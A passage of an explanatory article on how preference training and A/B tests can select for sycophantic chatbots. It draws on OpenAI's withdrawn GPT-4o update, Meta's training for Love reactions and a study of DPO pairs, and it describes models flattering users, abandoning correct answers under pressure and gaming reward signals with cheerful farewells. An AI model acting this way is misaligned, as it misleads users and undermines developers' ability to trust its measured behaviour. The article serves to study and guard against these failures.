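An offline score can also correlate highly with live results and still be wrong in close decisions, because a few large differences between models can produce most of the correlation. On the first 286 comparisons in Meta's audit, the calibrated score had a correlation of 0.96 with the live results. Yet about one in six of its "better" or "worse" calls had no significant live result in the same direction, and two were in the wrong direction. Han and colleagues propose using the Love score, together with other checks, to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts. The correlation supports using it to catch large drops, but the developer still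 needs a live test when two candidates have nearly equal scores.

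## Can a model pass both tests and still be worse for users?

Yes. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had done well both in offline tests and in an A/B test. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Both kinds of test can miss this fault because people often like flattery, and many offline scores come from people's preferences, while an A/B test records how people react.

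### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others OpenAI used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that repeats the training without the ratings reward.

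The offline results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began reverting to an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

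*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many candidates, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users.

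The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch harder to excuse.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose recent gains in maths, science and coding. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, which seems likely, the test compared two sycophantic models. An A/B test shows only how a candidate compares with the current model, so a fault that grows a little with each release can pass every time.

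### How much of this applies to DPO?

OpenAI trained this update with reinforcement learning, not DPO, so the case isn't direct evidence about the DPO loss. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that training then over-optimised the chat model against that reward model.

The lessons about data and testing still apply to DPO. If users' votes favour flattery, preference pairs built from those votes will too, and a DPO team can't correct this by lowering the weight of one reward. The A/B test has the same weakness however the developer trained the model.

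Lambert quotes John Schulman, PPO's lead author, as suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users do both whenever a product collects preferences from them. A separate rater has less reason to favour an answer because it praises the user's poem.

### Meta's test of training for hearts

In a three-way live test at Meta, Han and colleagues compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted Love reactions from users. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training favoured the one with the highest score. This method is also closer to reinforcement learning than to DPO.

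| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, offline | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so a 16% fall doesn't mean that people found the answers 16% less helpful. But the loss of helpfulness for each extra point of hearts clearly grew. The first 9.7-point rise in hearts came with a 4-point fall in helpfulness, and the next 18.3-point rise came with a further 12-point fall.

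At the higher weight, the model overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and closed conversations that weren't over. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The conspicuous farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts. Per million replies, the most heavily trained version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and wrote about 21,000 more replies containing "bye". Since such replies were about twice as likely as average to get a heart, the extra farewells would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues detected with a sentiment classifier and by reading examples, so banning the word "bye" would have left most of the effect in place.

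Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The published results of the live test don't include retention, accuracy or well-being, so we can't tell from them whether these users were better off. The version that did best on hearts had the lowest helpfulness score, and a team that looked only at hearts would have chosen it.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

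DPO can make a model more sycophantic without any feedback from users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each training stage. After the model answered a multiple-choice question, the user objected with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The test used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly. Olmo switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the later reinforcement learning made little difference.

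The DPO data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a search found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact. The model did not give up a correct answer in any of them. A judge model rated 5.9% of the chosen answers as agreeing with the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

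The increase depended on which models had written the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, which came from delta learning, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. In the same test, Qwen3 32B gave in to the user 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs alone raised Olmo's rate to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers cut it to 0.6%. Most of the other pairs used answers from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and these pairs produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

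Blank and colleagues propose that DPO teaches the model whatever distinguishes the writer of the chosen answers from the writer of the rejected ones. If so, the trained model's sycophancy should rise with the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen writer's sycophancy rate to the rejected writer's. Across 15 models trained on answers from different writers, this log ratio explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy. KTO, IPO and four other losses that use both good and bad examples increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen answers increased it less than half as much as DPO.

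This is strong evidence that the choice of writers matters, but weaker evidence that sycophancy passes from one model to another. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio also reflects a gap in ability. Several of the objections are instructions to correct the answer, and a model that has learned to follow instructions more closely might change its answer for that reason. The model trained on swapped pairs might have kept its answers because it had become worse at responding to a second message. The test can't rule this out because it doesn't check whether a model accepts a valid correction. It also covers only one kind of sycophancy, and only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

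Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it, although the same method had reduced a different fault by 63% when 30,000 pairs were removed. Changing the models that write the answers is more promising. DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose original pairs contained answers from many models, judged by a GPT model. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy rose to more than double its level after SFT. Before generating any pairs, a developer can run the same test on the models that will write the answers, and avoid combinations in which the model writing the preferred answers is much more sycophantic than the other.

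### Do people prefer flattery, and does it harm them?

Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published experiments on this question in *Science* in March 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the work, reports that 11 chat models approved of users' behaviour 49 percentage points more often than people, who approved 39% of the time. The researchers also gave the models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum. Most commenters had judged the writers of these stories to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

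In experiments with 2,405 people, those who had one conversation with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. But they also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

An A/B test would count users' trust and return visits as successes, but it wouldn't detect that a user never apologised. But the experiments measured attitudes after one conversation, so they don't show how many friendships suffer months later.

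Heavy use is not a safe sign of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this result doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users. But a rise in use could still include more people in trouble.

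### The case for trusting users

Users' choices are still evidence of an answer's value. Users know what they wanted from an answer, which an annotator following written guidelines may not. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return, and Han and colleagues found that the Love and helpfulness scores generally rose and fell together. Lambert asks whether the withdrawn GPT-4o was a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to answer that question.

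Some users also dislike the safer alternative. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, people complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a personality. A company should not overrule such preferences merely because it prefers a different tone.

The case for trusting users is strongest when they can check the result, such as whether code runs or an email sounds right. It is much weaker when they ask whether a business plan is sound or who was to blame for a quarrel, because flattery can hide the error they need to notice. Measuring retention doesn't solve this problem, since people in the Stanford experiments also wanted to return to the flattering model.

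A developer should therefore measure sycophancy separately by topic. Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### How good is the evidence for the safeguards?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

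OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides the best public evidence that such measurement can work. OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In a random sample of live answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

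These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't publish the actual rates or say how well its scores agree with people's judgements. If similar scorers guided the training and measured the result, the model may partly have learned to produce what the scorer rewards. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the worry that such training will eventually make flattery subtler instead of removing it. Keeping at least one sycophancy test out of training would help detect this. The test also needs a fixed limit, because a comparison with GG alone would have set a low standard. It needs to cover several behaviours, since a model that stands by its facts may still overpraise a bad poem.

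OpenAI now also replays recent conversations with a candidate model before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The candidate writes a new final answer, and a grader checks it for unwanted behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold after a release. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts. But for one kind of cheating with tools, the replays predicted a rate 21 times too low. OpenAI says the method could measure any behaviour, so a developer could add a grader for sycophancy. That grader could miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation, because each replay produces only one new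 answer.

OpenAI also searches logged conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse. Conversations where this happens are about twice as likely to contain breaches of its published rules for model behaviour. The method helps find answers that annoy people, but it can miss flattery, which usually pleases them.

In the one clear success for expert review, testers' unease about HH proved more reliable than the metrics. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have objected to models that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases giving testers a veto would delay. Experts can also help define bad answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that, by the company's own measurements, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

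There is less evidence for opt-in trials. OpenAI promised to use them for some releases, but its two posts contain no results from them. Volunteers may be keener on the product than most people, and even ordinary users liked HH in the A/B test. A trial might still help if volunteers explain what bothers them. Their comments would probably be more useful than their votes, because complaints from vocal users revealed the problem after launch.

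A long-run holdout group, which stays on the old model for months, could show effects that a one-week test misses. Neither OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update nor Meta's account of its Love experiment mentions one. The group would have to be large to detect rare harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the usual formula for an A/B test, detecting a 50% rise in that rate would take roughly 90,000 users in each group. A small company couldn't run a test that large, but it could survey a few thousand users about sleep, loneliness and decisions they regret, since comparing only how much the two groups use the product would repeat the original mistake.

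Meta's experiment directly supports limiting the weight of user signals, since the lower weight reduced helpfulness much less, although farewells still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A DPO team could do something similar by limiting the share of pairs that come from reactions and dropping any pair whose chosen answer fails an accuracy check. Even a weight of zero isn't enough to prevent sycophancy, because Olmo 3's DPO stage increased it without using thumbs or hearts from users.

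All these safeguards work only if someone is willing to act on them. Lambert reports that the people who train model behaviour at AI companies say they don't think about user retention. Even if so, a company that picks the candidate model with the most return visits selects for retention, whatever its trainers intend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.
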